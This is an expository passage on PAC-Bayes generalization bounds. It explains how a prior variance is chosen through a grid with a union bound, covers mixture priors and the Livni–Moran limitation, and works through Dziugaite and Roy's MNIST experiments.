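In an appendix to *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, first posted in 2020, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues broke the rule on purpose. They gave the prior its optimal variance after training, to measure how much of a bound comes from a poor choice of variance. They went further than the formula for σ*² by letting each weight have its own prior variance. The same calculation, done one weight at a time, then gives a best variance for weight i of σ_i² + (w_i − w_{P,i})², where σ_i² is its posterior variance, w_i its trained value and w_{P,i} the centre of the prior. The divergence becomes

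KL(Q‖P*) = ½ Σ ln(1 + (w_i − w_{P,i})²/σ_i²), summed over all k weights

The formula printed in the paper omits the square on the difference. Separate variances help most when training moves a few weights a long way. If all 1,000 weights in the running example move equally far, the sum is still 805 nats, but if 100 of them account for the whole squared distance of 40 and the others don't move, the sum drops to 186.

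Dziugaite and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 431,080 weights, separately on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. They also trained a fully connected network with 837,610 weights on MNIST. Each data set has 60,000 training images in ten classes. They ran stochastic gradient descent until the training error fell below a chosen level, and centred the posterior on the resulting weights. They centred the prior on weights trained on a fraction of the data, which they varied from zero upwards, and computed the bound from the remaining examples. A further run of gradient descent then adjusted the posterior variances to minimize the bound, while the formula set the prior variances. For comparison, they computed ordinary bounds with a single prior variance for all the weights.

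When the prior used no data and was centred at the random initialization, the optimal variances lowered the bound substantially. The benefit shrank as the prior used more data. At the data fractions where the ordinary bound was lowest, the optimal variances made little or no difference, and the best bound on MNIST stayed at about 11%, compared with 46% for the best bound published before this work. The posterior variances could differ across weights but remained close to equal. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that separate prior variances offer little advantage over a shared one.

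The formula for the best variance suggests why. In the ordinary bounds, the prior and posterior had the same variance, so the divergence was D²/(2σ_Q²), or kx/2 if we write x for D²/(kσ_Q²). The best shared variance reduces this to (k/2) ln(1 + x). In the running example x is 4, so the divergence falls from 2,000 to 805 nats. If the centre of the prior were close enough to the trained weights for x to be 0.1, the divergence would fall only from 50 to 48 nats.

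An invalid prior of this kind can only make the bound look better, so when it brings no improvement, no valid choice of variances is likely to bring one either (unless the final run of gradient descent stopped far from the optimum). The large improvement for a prior otherwise independent of the data is weaker evidence, because it relies on hundreds of thousands of variances taken from the trained weights. A valid bound would have to include a penalty for choosing them, so it could keep only part of the improvement.

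Pitas made a similar check on smaller fully connected networks, with 50,000 training images and a prior centred on the initial weights. He approximated the loss around the trained weights with a quadratic, which let him solve for the best variances directly. On MNIST, optimizing only the posterior variances, which keeps the bound valid, improved the bounds by 5–10% over the usual method of fitting them by gradient descent. Optimizing the prior variances as well, which makes the bound invalid, brought another 5–10%. Moving the centre of the prior from zero to the initial weights turned vacuous MNIST bounds into useful ones. On CIFAR-10, every bound was vacuous even with the invalid prior.

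## A predefined family of priors with a union bound

We can't know the best prior variance before training, but we can list candidate variances in advance and be fairly sure that one will be close to the best. The PAC-Bayes theorem applies to each corresponding prior. If we lower the failure probability allowed for each bound enough that all the bounds hold simultaneously with high probability, we can pick the prior that gives the smallest bound after training.

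### The grid theorem

Before seeing S, write down a finite or countable list of priors P_1, P_2, … (the **prior grid**) and give each one a **grid weight** α_j > 0, with the weights summing to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of S, for every j and every posterior Q at once,

kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P_j) + ln(1/α_j) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

To prove this, we apply the ordinary theorem to each P_j with failure probability α_jδ in place of δ. The numerator becomes KL(Q‖P_j) + ln(2√n/(α_jδ)), which equals the numerator above. The bound for P_j fails with probability at most α_jδ over the draw of S. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of these bounds fails is at most the sum of the α_jδ, which is at most δ. Otherwise all the bounds hold, including the one for whichever j the learner picks after training. Pinsker's inequality then gives the square-root form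 with the same numerator.

The grid weights α_j make each prior's set of bad samples small enough that the probabilities of all the sets add up to at most δ. This adds a **union term**, ln(1/α_j), to the complexity term of the bound. With M priors of equal weight it is ln M, so doubling M adds only 0.69 nats. Unequal weights make the union term smaller for some priors and larger for others, but the learner must choose the weights, like the priors, before seeing the sample. The method can't cover a continuum of priors directly, because only countably many priors can have positive weight if the weights have a finite sum.

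After training, the learner computes KL(Q‖P_j) + ln(1/α_j) for each j and picks the prior with the smallest value. For isotropic Gaussians, each KL term is a short formula, so searching a grid of thousands of priors takes almost no computing time. The learner can also adjust Q to suit the chosen prior and then choose again, because the bound holds simultaneously for all j and Q.

The guarantee covers only the priors on the list, so the learner gets the best listed prior, which approximates the exact optimum. In the running example, suppose the list consists of the 21 prior variances 1, ½, ¼, …, 2⁻²⁰ with equal weights. The exact best variance is 0.05, and the nearest on the list is 1/16, or 0.0625. It gives a divergence of 816 nats, compared with 805 at the optimum, and the union bound adds 3.0 nats, so the valid bound uses 816 + 3.0. Using 805 instead would be invalid, even though 0.05 is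 close to a listed variance. Extending the list after finding that the best variance lies beyond its end would also be invalid, because the list would then depend on S.

The union bound allows for the worst case, in which no two of the bounds fail on the same sample. Neighbouring priors in a grid are similar, so their bounds probably fail on many of the same samples, and the true chance that at least one bound fails is probably below δ.

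### Langford and Caruana's sequence of scales

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* credits Langford and Caruana's *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001) with the first geometric grid, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. Langford and Caruana borrowed the idea from structural risk minimization, a method for choosing among classes of predictors of increasing complexity. Each class gets a share of the failure probability, and the learner picks the class with the best resulting bound.

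Langford and Caruana first needed this technique for a competing bound, the tightest they knew for ordinary neural networks. That bound required a limit on the total size of the weights in each layer, which is unknown before training. They therefore stated the bound for every limit in a geometric sequence and gave the j-th version a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these probabilities add up to δ.

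They then used the same trick for the scale of a PAC-Bayes prior, an isotropic Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation bc^j for constants b and c and j = 1, 2, 3, … In the notation of the grid theorem, α_j = 6/(π²j²), so the union bound adds 0.50 + 2 ln j nats, which is 5.1 nats for the tenth scale and 9.7 for the hundredth. Because the weights have a finite sum, the list of scales can be infinite, and a growing sequence needs no upper limit on the scale.

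Their posterior was a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight. To find each variance, they searched for the amount of noise that, added to that weight alone, lowered the network's training accuracy by a fixed target of either 5 percentage points or 1. Adding noise to all the weights together usually lowered accuracy by more than the target, so they scaled all the variances down by a common factor until the drop matched it.

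Langford and Caruana tested the method on two problems, using networks with two hidden units. The samples were so small that even these networks could overfit them. The first problem was synthetic, with 100 training examples and 25 inputs. One input came from a Gaussian centred on the label, −1 or +1, and the other 24 were noise. The second used 200 examples from ADULT, a standard set of census records.

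The PAC-Bayes bounds were two to three orders of magnitude lower than the older ones, which in places exceeded 100 even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. Langford and Caruana admit that the comparison is not quite fair, because the coin form stays below 1 however large its numerator is. So they also plotted the numerator for a training set of 100 examples, and it stayed below 100 nats. This is a fairly weak test, because with zero training error, a numerator of 100 nats on 100 examples gives a bound of 63%, while guessing between two equally common labels is wrong only 50% of the time. The numerator would have to be below 69 nats to beat guessing. Langford and Caruana report the bounds only as curves, which lie below 0.8 on the synthetic problem and below 0.6 on ADULT.

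They also tested whether they could use the bound to decide when to stop training. On both problems it was lowest after the network had processed about 12,000 training examples, counting repeats. The true error, estimated on a large test set, was lowest at about 6,000 on the synthetic problem and 18,000 on ADULT, so the bound was only a rough guide, though the older bound had no minimum. The noise did less harm than expected, raising the true error on ADULT by about half a percentage point when the target increase in training error was a full point.

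### One mixture prior in place of the grid

There is another way to get the same result, without a union bound. Suppose the grid weights sum to exactly 1, and let P̄ = Σ α_jP_j be the **mixture prior**, the weighted average of all the priors in the grid. We know P̄ before seeing the sample, so the ordinary theorem applies to it as it would to any other prior. For every Q and every j,

KL(Q‖P̄) ≤ KL(Q‖P_j) + ln(1/α_j)

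The inequality holds because P̄ gives any set of predictors at least α_j times the probability that P_j gives it. The density ratio dQ/dP̄ is therefore at most 1/α_j times dQ/dP_j, and taking logarithms and averaging under Q gives the inequality. Substituting it into the ordinary theorem for P̄ recovers the grid theorem for all j at once. The bound from the mixture prior is thus never worse than the bound from the grid, and the union bound's log(1/α_j) term comes from replacing the mixture with a single component.

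The mixture prior P̄ sometimes gives a much better bound than the grid. Suppose P_1 puts all its probability on one predictor, P_2 puts all its probability on another, and the weights are equal. If Q splits its probability evenly between the two predictors, KL(Q‖P_1) and KL(Q‖P_2) are both infinite, so the grid bound is vacuous. But Q equals P̄, so KL(Q‖P̄) is zero.

For Gaussians, the drawback is that KL(Q‖P̄) contains the average logarithm of a sum of densities, which usually has no closed form. The learner could estimate it by sampling from Q, at the price of another margin for sampling error. A simpler option is the upper bound

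KL(Q‖P̄) ≤ −ln Σ α_j e^(−KL(Q‖P_j))

which follows from Jensen's inequality, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex. It needs only the divergences the learner has already computed, and it is never larger than the best value of KL(Q‖P_j) + ln(1/α_j). With equal weights it can recover part of the union cost but never more than all of it.

In the running example, the formula recovers almost nothing. The second-best prior on the list has variance 1/32 and a divergence of 870 nats, about 53 more than the best, so its term in the sum is smaller by a factor of about e⁵³. The exact divergence from the mixture would be barely smaller, because nearly every weight vector drawn from Q has a far higher density under the best grid prior than under any other. In a finer grid, several neighbouring priors would be almost equally good, and the formula would recover more.

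The equivalence explains why van Erven calls PAC-Bayes a continuous union bound. If each P_j puts all its probability on a single predictor, the mixture prior is a distribution over predictors. A posterior concentrated on predictor j then has a divergence of ln(1/α_j), and the theorem becomes a weighted union bound over predictors. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) makes the same observation about a prior that favours networks with short compressed descriptions. The paper refines this prior to get the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, a large image-classification problem.

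### Limits that every grid inherits

A grid can do no better than its mixture prior, so any lower limit on the divergence from fixed priors also applies to grids. The mutual information between the sample and the predictor is one such limit on the average divergence, so the divergence from the best grid prior plus its union-bound penalty must average at least that much. For the coin-flip memorizer, this average is at least 6,931 nats for any grid that is independent of the labels, whatever its length or spacing.

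The memorizer learned nothing, so its large divergence was appropriate. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) gives a more troubling case, in which learning is easy but the divergence can still be arbitrarily large. The inputs are whole numbers from 1 to N, and the predictors are thresholds, which label every number up to some point −1 and every larger number +1. One of these thresholds labels every input correctly.

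This is an easy learning problem. A learner that returns any threshold that fits the sample errs only between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. Fewer than 50 examples are enough to get the error below 25% with 99% confidence, whatever N is.

A PAC-Bayes bound can be far above the true error. Suppose the inputs are uniform over the 2⁶⁴ numbers that fit in 64 bits, the true threshold is in the middle, and the learner sees 50 examples. It puts its threshold at the largest negative example. The true error averages about 2%. But the learned threshold varies over a vast range from sample to sample, so even with the expected posterior as the prior, the divergence averages about 41 nats. With zero training error and δ = 0.05, that divergence gives a bound of 61%. The divergence grows without limit as the number of possible inputs increases.

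This learner could do better by rounding its threshold to one of 100 evenly spaced values. With a uniform prior over those values, the KL term would be ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. That works for uniform inputs but would fail if all the inputs were crowded between two neighbouring thresholds. For any distribution of inputs known in advance, some short list of thresholds works well, so no single distribution makes every algorithm fail.

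Livni and Moran nevertheless proved that for any algorithm, sample size and number K, if N is large enough, there is a distribution, with labels given by a threshold, that is hard for the algorithm whatever the prior. For every prior, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, either KL(Q‖P) exceeds K or the true error exceeds 25%. This holds even if the prior depends on the distribution, so it covers the expected posterior and, through the mixture, every grid.

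The proof constructs the bad distribution from the algorithm. Ramsey theory, which studies the regular patterns that any sufficiently large structure must contain, guarantees a large set of inputs on which the algorithm's predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the numbers rather than their values. Livni and Moran make the inputs uniform over this set, with the true threshold in the middle. An algorithm that has learned the task must predict mostly −1 at the low end and mostly +1 at the high end, so its probability of predicting +1 must jump as the input moves past some example in the sample. Moving that example moves the jump with it. The jump can therefore occur in a huge number of places, and no single prior can be close to most of the resulting posteriors.

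The NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) records two objections. Reviewers said that the paper used a PAC-Bayes bound that was far from the tightest. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's tighter bound can fail too, which makes sense because it contains the same KL divergence. Reviewers also said that one-dimensional classification is of little practical interest. Livni and Moran replied that the result carries over to any class of predictors that contains the one-dimensional thresholds, such as linear classifiers in higher dimensions.

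*The Bayesian Stability Zoo (2023)* extends the limit to every class with infinite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner who predicts labels one at a time. If this number is unbounded, the class contains copies of the threshold problem of every size, so Livni and Moran's theorem applies to it.

A more serious reservation, which Livni and Moran raise themselves, is that their lower limit on the divergence depends on a logarithm of N iterated as many times as there are examples. For N = 2⁶⁴ and ten examples, this iterated logarithm is undefined, because its argument becomes negative after a few steps, so the theorem gives no limit. Their result leaves open whether some algorithm could have a good PAC-Bayes bound with a sample size that grows only like log* N, the number of times the logarithm must be applied to N to reach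 1 or less. For N = 2⁶⁴ and logarithms to base 2, log* N is 5. The theorem shows that PAC-Bayes with a fixed prior cannot explain all successful learning, but it doesn't imply a bad bound for any particular network and data set.

Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, got around the limit by imagining a second, "ghost" sample of n examples from the same distribution. They match each training example with a ghost example and let the prior depend on all n pairs, but not on which member of each pair belongs to the training sample. For thresholds, the prior can be uniform over the 2n thresholds located at the inputs in these pairs. The learner in the example above always picks one of them, so the divergence is ln(2n), or 4.6 nats for 50 examples, however large N is. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that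 the class can label in every possible way, which is 1 for thresholds. For a class with VC dimension d, a suitable learner has a divergence of at most d ln(2n).

This doesn't contradict Livni and Moran, because such a prior depends on the training sample. The proof still works because, even once the pairs are known, a fair coin flip decides which member of each pair the learner saw. The result is mainly about how fast the error falls as n grows. With the constants in the theorem of Grünwald and colleagues, the term for 95% confidence alone exceeds 1 until n reaches about 270,000, although their bound on the average error doesn't include that term.

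### Which choices need a grid

The learner may tune anything that affects only Q after seeing the sample, without correcting the bound, because the theorem holds for all posteriors at once. This includes the centre of Q, the variance of each weight, the length of training and the choice of training algorithm. It also includes Langford and Caruana's accuracy target, so they needed no correction when they plotted the bound for a range of targets to see which gave the lowest value.

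If the theorem fixes something before the sample is drawn, a learner who wants to choose it afterwards needs a grid of candidates. This applies to the prior's variance and centre, and to the choice between two bounds with different proofs. Choosing between the coin form and the square-root form needs no union bound, because one implies the other. A developer could also list candidates in advance for the clipping threshold in Tang and colleagues' bound for RLHF.

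The most common parameter of this kind outside the prior is the temperature λ in bounds of Catoni's type. The simplest such bound holds with probability at least 1−δ, for all Q at once, for any λ > 0 fixed in advance:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ

(This λ divides the divergence, unlike the λ in McAllester's linear bound, which multiplies it.) A large λ makes the last term small and the middle term large. The bound is smallest at λ* = √(8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))), which depends on Q and therefore on the sample. Van Erven shows how to get close to λ* with a union bound.

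Take M values of λ, each c times the one before, and give each a failure probability of δ/M. Write A = KL(Q‖P) + ln(M/δ). With probability at least 1−δ, the bound λ/(8n) + A/λ on the gap between true and training error then holds for every λ on the list. It would be smallest at λ* = √(8nA), where it equals √(A/(2n)). If the nearest value on the list is λ*e^t, the bound there is

√(A/(8n)) · (e^t + e^(−t)) = √(A/(2n)) · cosh t

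If λ* lies within the grid's range, |t| is at most ½ ln c. Choosing λ from the grid therefore multiplies the penalty by at most cosh(½ ln c) and adds ln M nats to the numerator. Van Erven's version rounds λ down to the next grid value, which is simpler but gives a larger factor, √c.

Since the KL divergence is never negative, λ* is at least √(8n ln(1/δ)), and if λ* is more than 4n, the bound is vacuous. The candidate values therefore only need to cover the range between these limits, which is about 490 to 40,000 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Seven values, each twice the one before, are enough. The union bound over them adds 1.9 nats, and using the nearest value instead of λ* raises the penalty by at most 6%. With 47 values, each 1.1 times the one before, the figures are 3.9 nats and about 0.1%. The coin form has no λ to choose, but its ln(2√n) term adds 5.3 nats, so the two approaches give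 similar bounds.

An infinite list removes the need for an upper limit. Zhou and colleagues use a version of Catoni's bound that lets the learner optimize over all λ > 1 after seeing the sample. This adds 2 ln(ln(c²λ)/ln c) to the numerator, which is multiplied by the ratio c. The double logarithm arises because the position j of λ in a geometric list grows like ln λ, and weights that fall like 1/j², as in Langford and Caruana's sequence, add a term of 2 ln j. For λ = 10,000 and c = 1.1, the added term is about 9 nats before multiplication by c.

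*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* compares the grid with another valid method, which chooses λ on half of the sample and computes the bound on the other half. Even if this method finds the best λ, halving the number of examples increases the penalty by a factor of about √2, far more than a grid of seven values does.

Van Erven also describes a case in which λ needs no grid. For a plain union bound over countably many predictors, the best λ for each predictor depends on the predictor's weight and true distribution of losses, but not on the sample. Each predictor can therefore have its own λ, fixed in advance, even though nobody knows the value of that λ. The learner may then use whichever λ gives the smallest bound, because the guarantee for the unknown best λ implies the guarantee for every other λ. This argument doesn't carry over to a general posterior, whose KL divergence changes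 with the sample.

A learner who needs grids of both prior variances and λ can give each pair of values the product of its two weights. The union-bound penalties then add. For the 21 variances and seven values of λ above, the total is ln 147, or 5.0 nats.

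## What the grid adds to the bound

When the learner uses a grid prior P_j instead of the exact best prior in the family, P*, the numerator of the bound is

KL(Q‖P*) + [KL(Q‖P_j) − KL(Q‖P*)] + ln(1/α_j) + ln(2√n/δ)

The invalid bound, which treats P* as if the learner had fixed it in advance, has only the first and last of these terms. The grid adds the two in the middle. The **rounding term**, the difference in brackets, is the extra divergence from using a grid prior instead of the exact optimum. The **union term**, ln(1/α_j), accounts for selecting prior j after seeing the sample.

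A finer grid has a smaller rounding term and a larger union term. In the running example, the 21 variances from 1 down to 2⁻²⁰ gave a rounding term of 11.6 nats and a union term of 3.0. That grid is too coarse, because placing one more variance between each pair of neighbours would cut the rounding term to 4.0 nats and raise the union term by only 0.7.

### Equal weights or an infinite list

With equal weights on J priors, the union bound adds ln J for every prior. With Langford and Caruana's weights, 6/(π²j²), it adds 2 ln j + 0.5 for the prior in position j, and the list can be infinite. The infinite list adds less than equal weights only for positions below about 0.78√J. With 156 equally weighted priors, the added term is 5.0 nats for each, and the infinite list adds less only for its first nine priors. It adds 0.5 nats for the first prior and 10.6 for the 156th.

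Equal weights are the better choice when the learner can name limits that almost certainly contain the best variance. The limits can be wide, because the term added by the union bound grows with the logarithm of the number of priors. Extending a grid from six orders of magnitude to twelve, with the same spacing, adds 0.7 nats. Extending the six-order grid to run from 10⁻³⁰⁸ to 10³⁰⁸, roughly the range of positive double-precision numbers, adds 4.6 nats.

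The infinite list suits a learner who can't name limits for the variance, or who has a good guess at the best one. The guess goes in position 1, and the list then alternates between smaller and larger variances, moving outwards. Suppose the learner in the running example guesses a variance of 1 and moves in steps of 9%. The best variance, 0.05, is about 33 steps below the guess, at about position 66, and using it adds 8.9 nats. The list would add less than the 156 equal weights only if the guess were within a factor of about 1.4 of the best variance.

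Other decreasing weights are possible, but if the list is infinite, the union bound can't add only ln j plus a constant for every jth entry. The weights would have to fall like 1/j, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges.

### The best spacing for one variance

The excess divergence from a wrong prior variance depends only on the ratio of that variance to the best one, so the grid should be evenly spaced in the logarithm of the variance. Let h be the spacing and B the total length of the grid, both measured in ln σ_P². The grid then has about B/h priors, and a union bound that weights them equally adds a term of ln(B/h).

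If the best variance lies within the grid's range, the nearest grid point is at most h/2 away. An error of Δ in the log-variance adds about kΔ²/4 nats, so the rounding cost is at most about kh²/16. In total, the grid adds at most

ln(B/h) + kh²/16

The derivative with respect to h is −1/h + kh/8, which is zero at

h = √(8/k)

At this spacing the rounding cost is at most half a nat, whatever the size of the network, and the total is

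ln B + ½ ln(k/8) + ½

With this grid spacing, rounding the best variance to a grid point adds at most half a nat, and about a sixth of a nat on average if the best variance is equally likely to fall anywhere between two grid points. The learner can choose the spacing before training because it depends only on the number of weights.

The total that the grid adds to the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights, k, even though the increase in the bound from a given error in the variance is proportional to k. The rounding term is quadratic in the error, so a grid 10 times finer offsets a 100-fold increase in the number of weights. That grid has 10 times as many priors, which raises the union bound term by only 2.3 nats. For a range of six orders of magnitude, the grid adds about 5.5 nats for a thousand weights, 9.0 for a million and 12.4 for a billion.

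The ½ ln k term has the same form as a standard result in data compression, in which describing one fitted parameter takes about ½ ln n nats for a sample of n observations. Here the k weights take the place of the observations, because they determine the best variance to a relative precision of about 1/√k. A much finer grid would specify extra digits of the variance that hardly affect the bound.

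A small error in the spacing h matters little, but a spacing that is too fine is safer than one that is too coarse. Halving h from its best value adds 0.3 nats, and doubling it adds 0.8. A spacing ten times too fine adds 1.8 nats, while one ten times too coarse adds about 47.

The temperature λ in Catoni's bounds has a similar trade-off. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* recommends a ratio between neighbouring values that is small enough to keep the penalty close to its minimum but large enough to keep the number of values down. For λ, a ratio of 2 was fine, because rounding multiplies the penalty by a factor that doesn't depend on k. The same ratio between prior variances can add 30 nats for a thousand weights and 30,000 for a million. (Grids for parameters like λ are still in use. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, from 2025, includes a derivation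 with one.)

A bound with a smaller union term can also be looser overall. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) has a bound whose union term is only ln(2 + ln n), or 2.4 nats for n = 10,000, but which multiplies the KL divergence by e. With a divergence of 805 nats, this would add about 1,380 nats. The smaller union term could make up for the increase only if the divergence were a few nats.

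### The running example with a full grid

Suppose the learner in the running example considers prior variances from 10⁻⁴ to 10². The log-range is B = 6 ln 10, or 13.8, and with k = 1,000 the best spacing is 0.089, so neighbouring variances differ by about 9%. Covering the range, including both ends, takes 156 priors. The union bound over these priors adds ln 156, or 5.05 nats, and rounding to the grid adds at most half a nat, so the grid adds at most about 5.6 nats in total.

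The next table compares this grid with others over the same range. The rounding penalties assume the worst-case position of the best variance and a learner that uses whichever neighbouring prior gives the smaller divergence. The gap terms combine these penalties with the divergence of 805 nats at the optimum.

| Ratio between neighbours | Number of priors | Union cost, in nats | Largest rounding cost, in nats | Total, in nats | Gap term |
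|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1.95 | 309.5 | 311.5 | 0.2371 |
| 2 | 21 | 3.04 | 29.83 | 32.87 | 0.2057 |
| 1.25 | 63 | 4.14 | 3.11 | 7.25 | 0.2025 |
| 1.09 | 156 | 5.05 | 0.50 | 5.55 | 0.2023 |
| 1.01 | 1,390 | 7.24 | 0.01 | 7.24 | 0.2025 |

With the grid of 156 priors, the gap term is 0.2023, compared with 0.2016 for the invalid optimum and 0.303 for a fixed variance of 1. The grid therefore gives about 99% of the reduction that knowing the best variance would give. It does slightly better here than in the worst case because one of its variances, 0.0513, is close to the best one. Rounding to that variance adds only 0.15 nats, so the grid adds 5.2 nats in total.

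Even an extremely fine grid increases the bound by an acceptable amount. In their ImageNet work, Zhou and colleagues treat each prior variance as a 32-bit floating-point number. With equal weights on the roughly 4.3 billion possible values, the penalty for each variance is 32 ln 2, or 22.2 nats, and rounding has practically no effect on the bound. In the running example, this would give a gap term of 0.2044. Zhou and colleagues describe such adjustments as typically negligible, which is certainly true for one variance and ImageNet's 1.2 million training images.

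*Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds* (Reeb, Doerr and colleagues, 2018) tests how the fineness of a grid affects a bound in practice. It uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, to predict a number from several inputs. A few hyperparameters define the prior, such as the typical size of the function's values and the distance over which the function varies. Reeb and colleagues train these as continuous quantities, then round the logarithm of each to two decimal places between −6 and 6. Each hyperparameter then has 1,201 possible values and adds 7.1 nats to the bound's complexity term.

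To check this choice, they generated artificial data with three inputs and 2,000 training examples, and fitted a process with four hyperparameters. They varied the range of the grid and rounded the logarithms to zero, one, two or four decimal places, averaging over 68 repetitions. The results changed visibly between rounding to whole numbers and rounding to one decimal place. Using more decimal places hardly changed the KL divergence or the training error, so a finer grid only increased the penalty from the union bound.

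The spacing formula gives a similar answer. In their setting, the divergence reduces to one between two Gaussians over the function's values at the 2,000 training inputs, so k = 2,000 and √(8/k) gives a spacing of 0.063. This lies between the spacings for rounding to one decimal place (0.1) and two (0.01). The agreement is only rough because their posterior also depends on the hyperparameters, so rounding can change the training error as well as the divergence.

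### Dziugaite and Roy's grid

In their 2017 experiment on handwritten digits, Dziugaite and Roy used a grid to choose the prior variance, which they call λ. (It has nothing to do with the λ in Catoni's bounds.) The grid consists of the values

λ = c·exp(−j/b) for j = 1, 2, 3, …

with b = 100 and c = 0.1. The variances start just below 0.1 and fall by 1% at each step, without end, so the spacing is h = 1/b = 0.01. The weights are those of Langford and Caruana. (The paper's text gives the failure probability for position j as 6/(π²j²), without the factor δ, but the final formula includes it. Pitas, who uses the same grid, writes 6δ/(π²j²).)

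They first trained each network in the usual way, for 20 passes through the 55,000 images. Then they ran 200,000 steps of gradient descent on the bound itself, adjusting the centre of the posterior, the posterior variance of every weight and the prior variance together. The prior variance started at e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025. Gradient descent can't move along a list of separate values, so they treated λ as continuous, replacing j by b ln(c/λ). The union cost then becomes a smooth function of λ,

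2 ln(b ln(c/λ)) + ln(π²/6)

During this stage, Dziugaite and Roy also replaced the coin form with the square-root form and the error rate with a smooth loss. The guarantee still holds, because only the final calculation has to follow the theorem. For that calculation, they rounded λ up or down to a value on the grid, whichever gave the smaller bound, and computed the coin form with the actual error rate on the training images.

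For the network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the KL divergence was 5,144 nats. At the starting value λ = e⁻⁶, the position on the list is j ≈ 370 and the union bound adds 12.3 nats. This would change little at other plausible values, to about 11 nats if λ ended up seven times larger or 13 if it ended up seven times smaller. With 471,000 weights, rounding λ adds at most 471,000 × 0.01²/16, or 2.9 nats.

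The grid therefore added about 15 nats, or 0.3% of the divergence, and raised the final bound by about 0.03 percentage points, to 0.161. Maurer's version of the theorem would have offset 4.8 of those nats for Dziugaite and Roy's sample, because it has ln(2√n/δ) where the older form they used has ln(n/δ).

Their value of b was close to the best. With weights that fall like 1/j², the union-bound term contains 2 ln(1/h) instead of ln(1/h), and the best spacing becomes 4/√k. For this network, that spacing is 0.0058, or b ≈ 170. Using it would have saved less than one nat.

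They repeated the experiment with larger and deeper networks. The table gives the results and the largest possible increase from rounding for each network, calculated from its number of weights. The test errors are for the randomized networks.

| Hidden layers | Weights | KL(Q‖P), in nats | Largest rounding cost, in nats | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 2.9 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
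| 1 of 1,200 units | 943,000 | 5,977 | 5.9 | 0.035 | 0.179 |
| 2 of 300 units | 326,000 | 5,791 | 2.0 | 0.034 | 0.170 |
| 2 of 600 units | 832,000 | 6,534 | 5.2 | 0.033 | 0.186 |
| 2 of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 14.9 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
| 3 of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 7.5 | 0.032 | 0.201 |
| 1 of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 3.0 | 0.503 | 1.352 |

Dziugaite and Roy used the same grid spacing for every network, so the rounding penalty grows in proportion to the number of weights. Even for the largest network, it is less than 0.2% of the divergence. The bound grows much more slowly than the network. With two hidden layers, going from 300 to 1,200 units per layer multiplies the number of weights by seven but raises the bound only from 0.170 to 0.223. The test error barely changes, so the larger bounds come from the method and not from worse predictions.

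The grid does not cause the vacuous result for random labels. The divergence is more than 3.6 nats per training image, and removing the grid's 15 nats would leave the bound at 1.352. With Q = P, the network would guess, the divergence would be zero, and the bound for the same data would be much better, at about 52%. Dziugaite and Roy note that, ideally, the training error would have risen to nearly 50% as the divergence fell towards zero. It rose only to 11%, so gradient descent stopped far from the best posterior.

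The symmetry of the networks may loosen these bounds more than the grid does. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weight vector but not the predictions, so a layer of 600 units has 600! equivalent arrangements. Dziugaite and Roy show that if the prior gives all of them equal density, spreading the posterior evenly over them can lower the divergence by up to the logarithm of their number. For 600 units that is about 3,240 nats, more than 200 times what the grid added. But they found no practical way to calculate the improvement. Centring the prior on the initial weights avoids some of this looseness, because the prior then gives one arrangement more probability than the others.

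### Leaving out the union cost

The correction for one variance is so small that someone might leave it out. In the running example, that would lower the gap term by less than 0.1 percentage points, and rounding the result to two decimal places would hide the difference.

If the learner picks the best of the 156 priors but uses δ = 0.05 for each, the stated 95% confidence is unproven. The union bound shows only that the probability of at least one of the 156 bounds failing is at most 156 × 0.05 = 7.8, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The actual probability may well be below 5%, but a reader would have to take that on trust, and a PAC-Bayes bound is meant to make such trust unnecessary.

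The correction for choosing a prior from a grid can be made to the confidence level instead of the bound. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) keeps the same δ for every prior on its grid and multiplies δ by the number of priors to get the total failure probability. A total of 0.05 with 156 priors requires δ = 0.00032 for each prior, which adds ln 156 to the numerator as before. The same calculation gives a valid confidence level for a bound computed without the correction. If the learner used δ = 0.0001 and chose from 156 priors listed in advance, the bound holds with probability at least 98.4%.

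The learner doesn't even have to find the nearest grid point. The grid theorem implies that, with probability at least 1−δ, the following holds for every Q whose best prior variance lies between 10⁻⁴ and 10²:

kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P*) + 5.6 + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

Here P* is the prior with the exact best variance, so the learner can use the formula for σ*² directly and add 5.6 nats (for k = 1,000). The grid appears only in the proof. Theoretical papers often use a grid this way, to replace the prior variance with a formula that depends on the trained weights.

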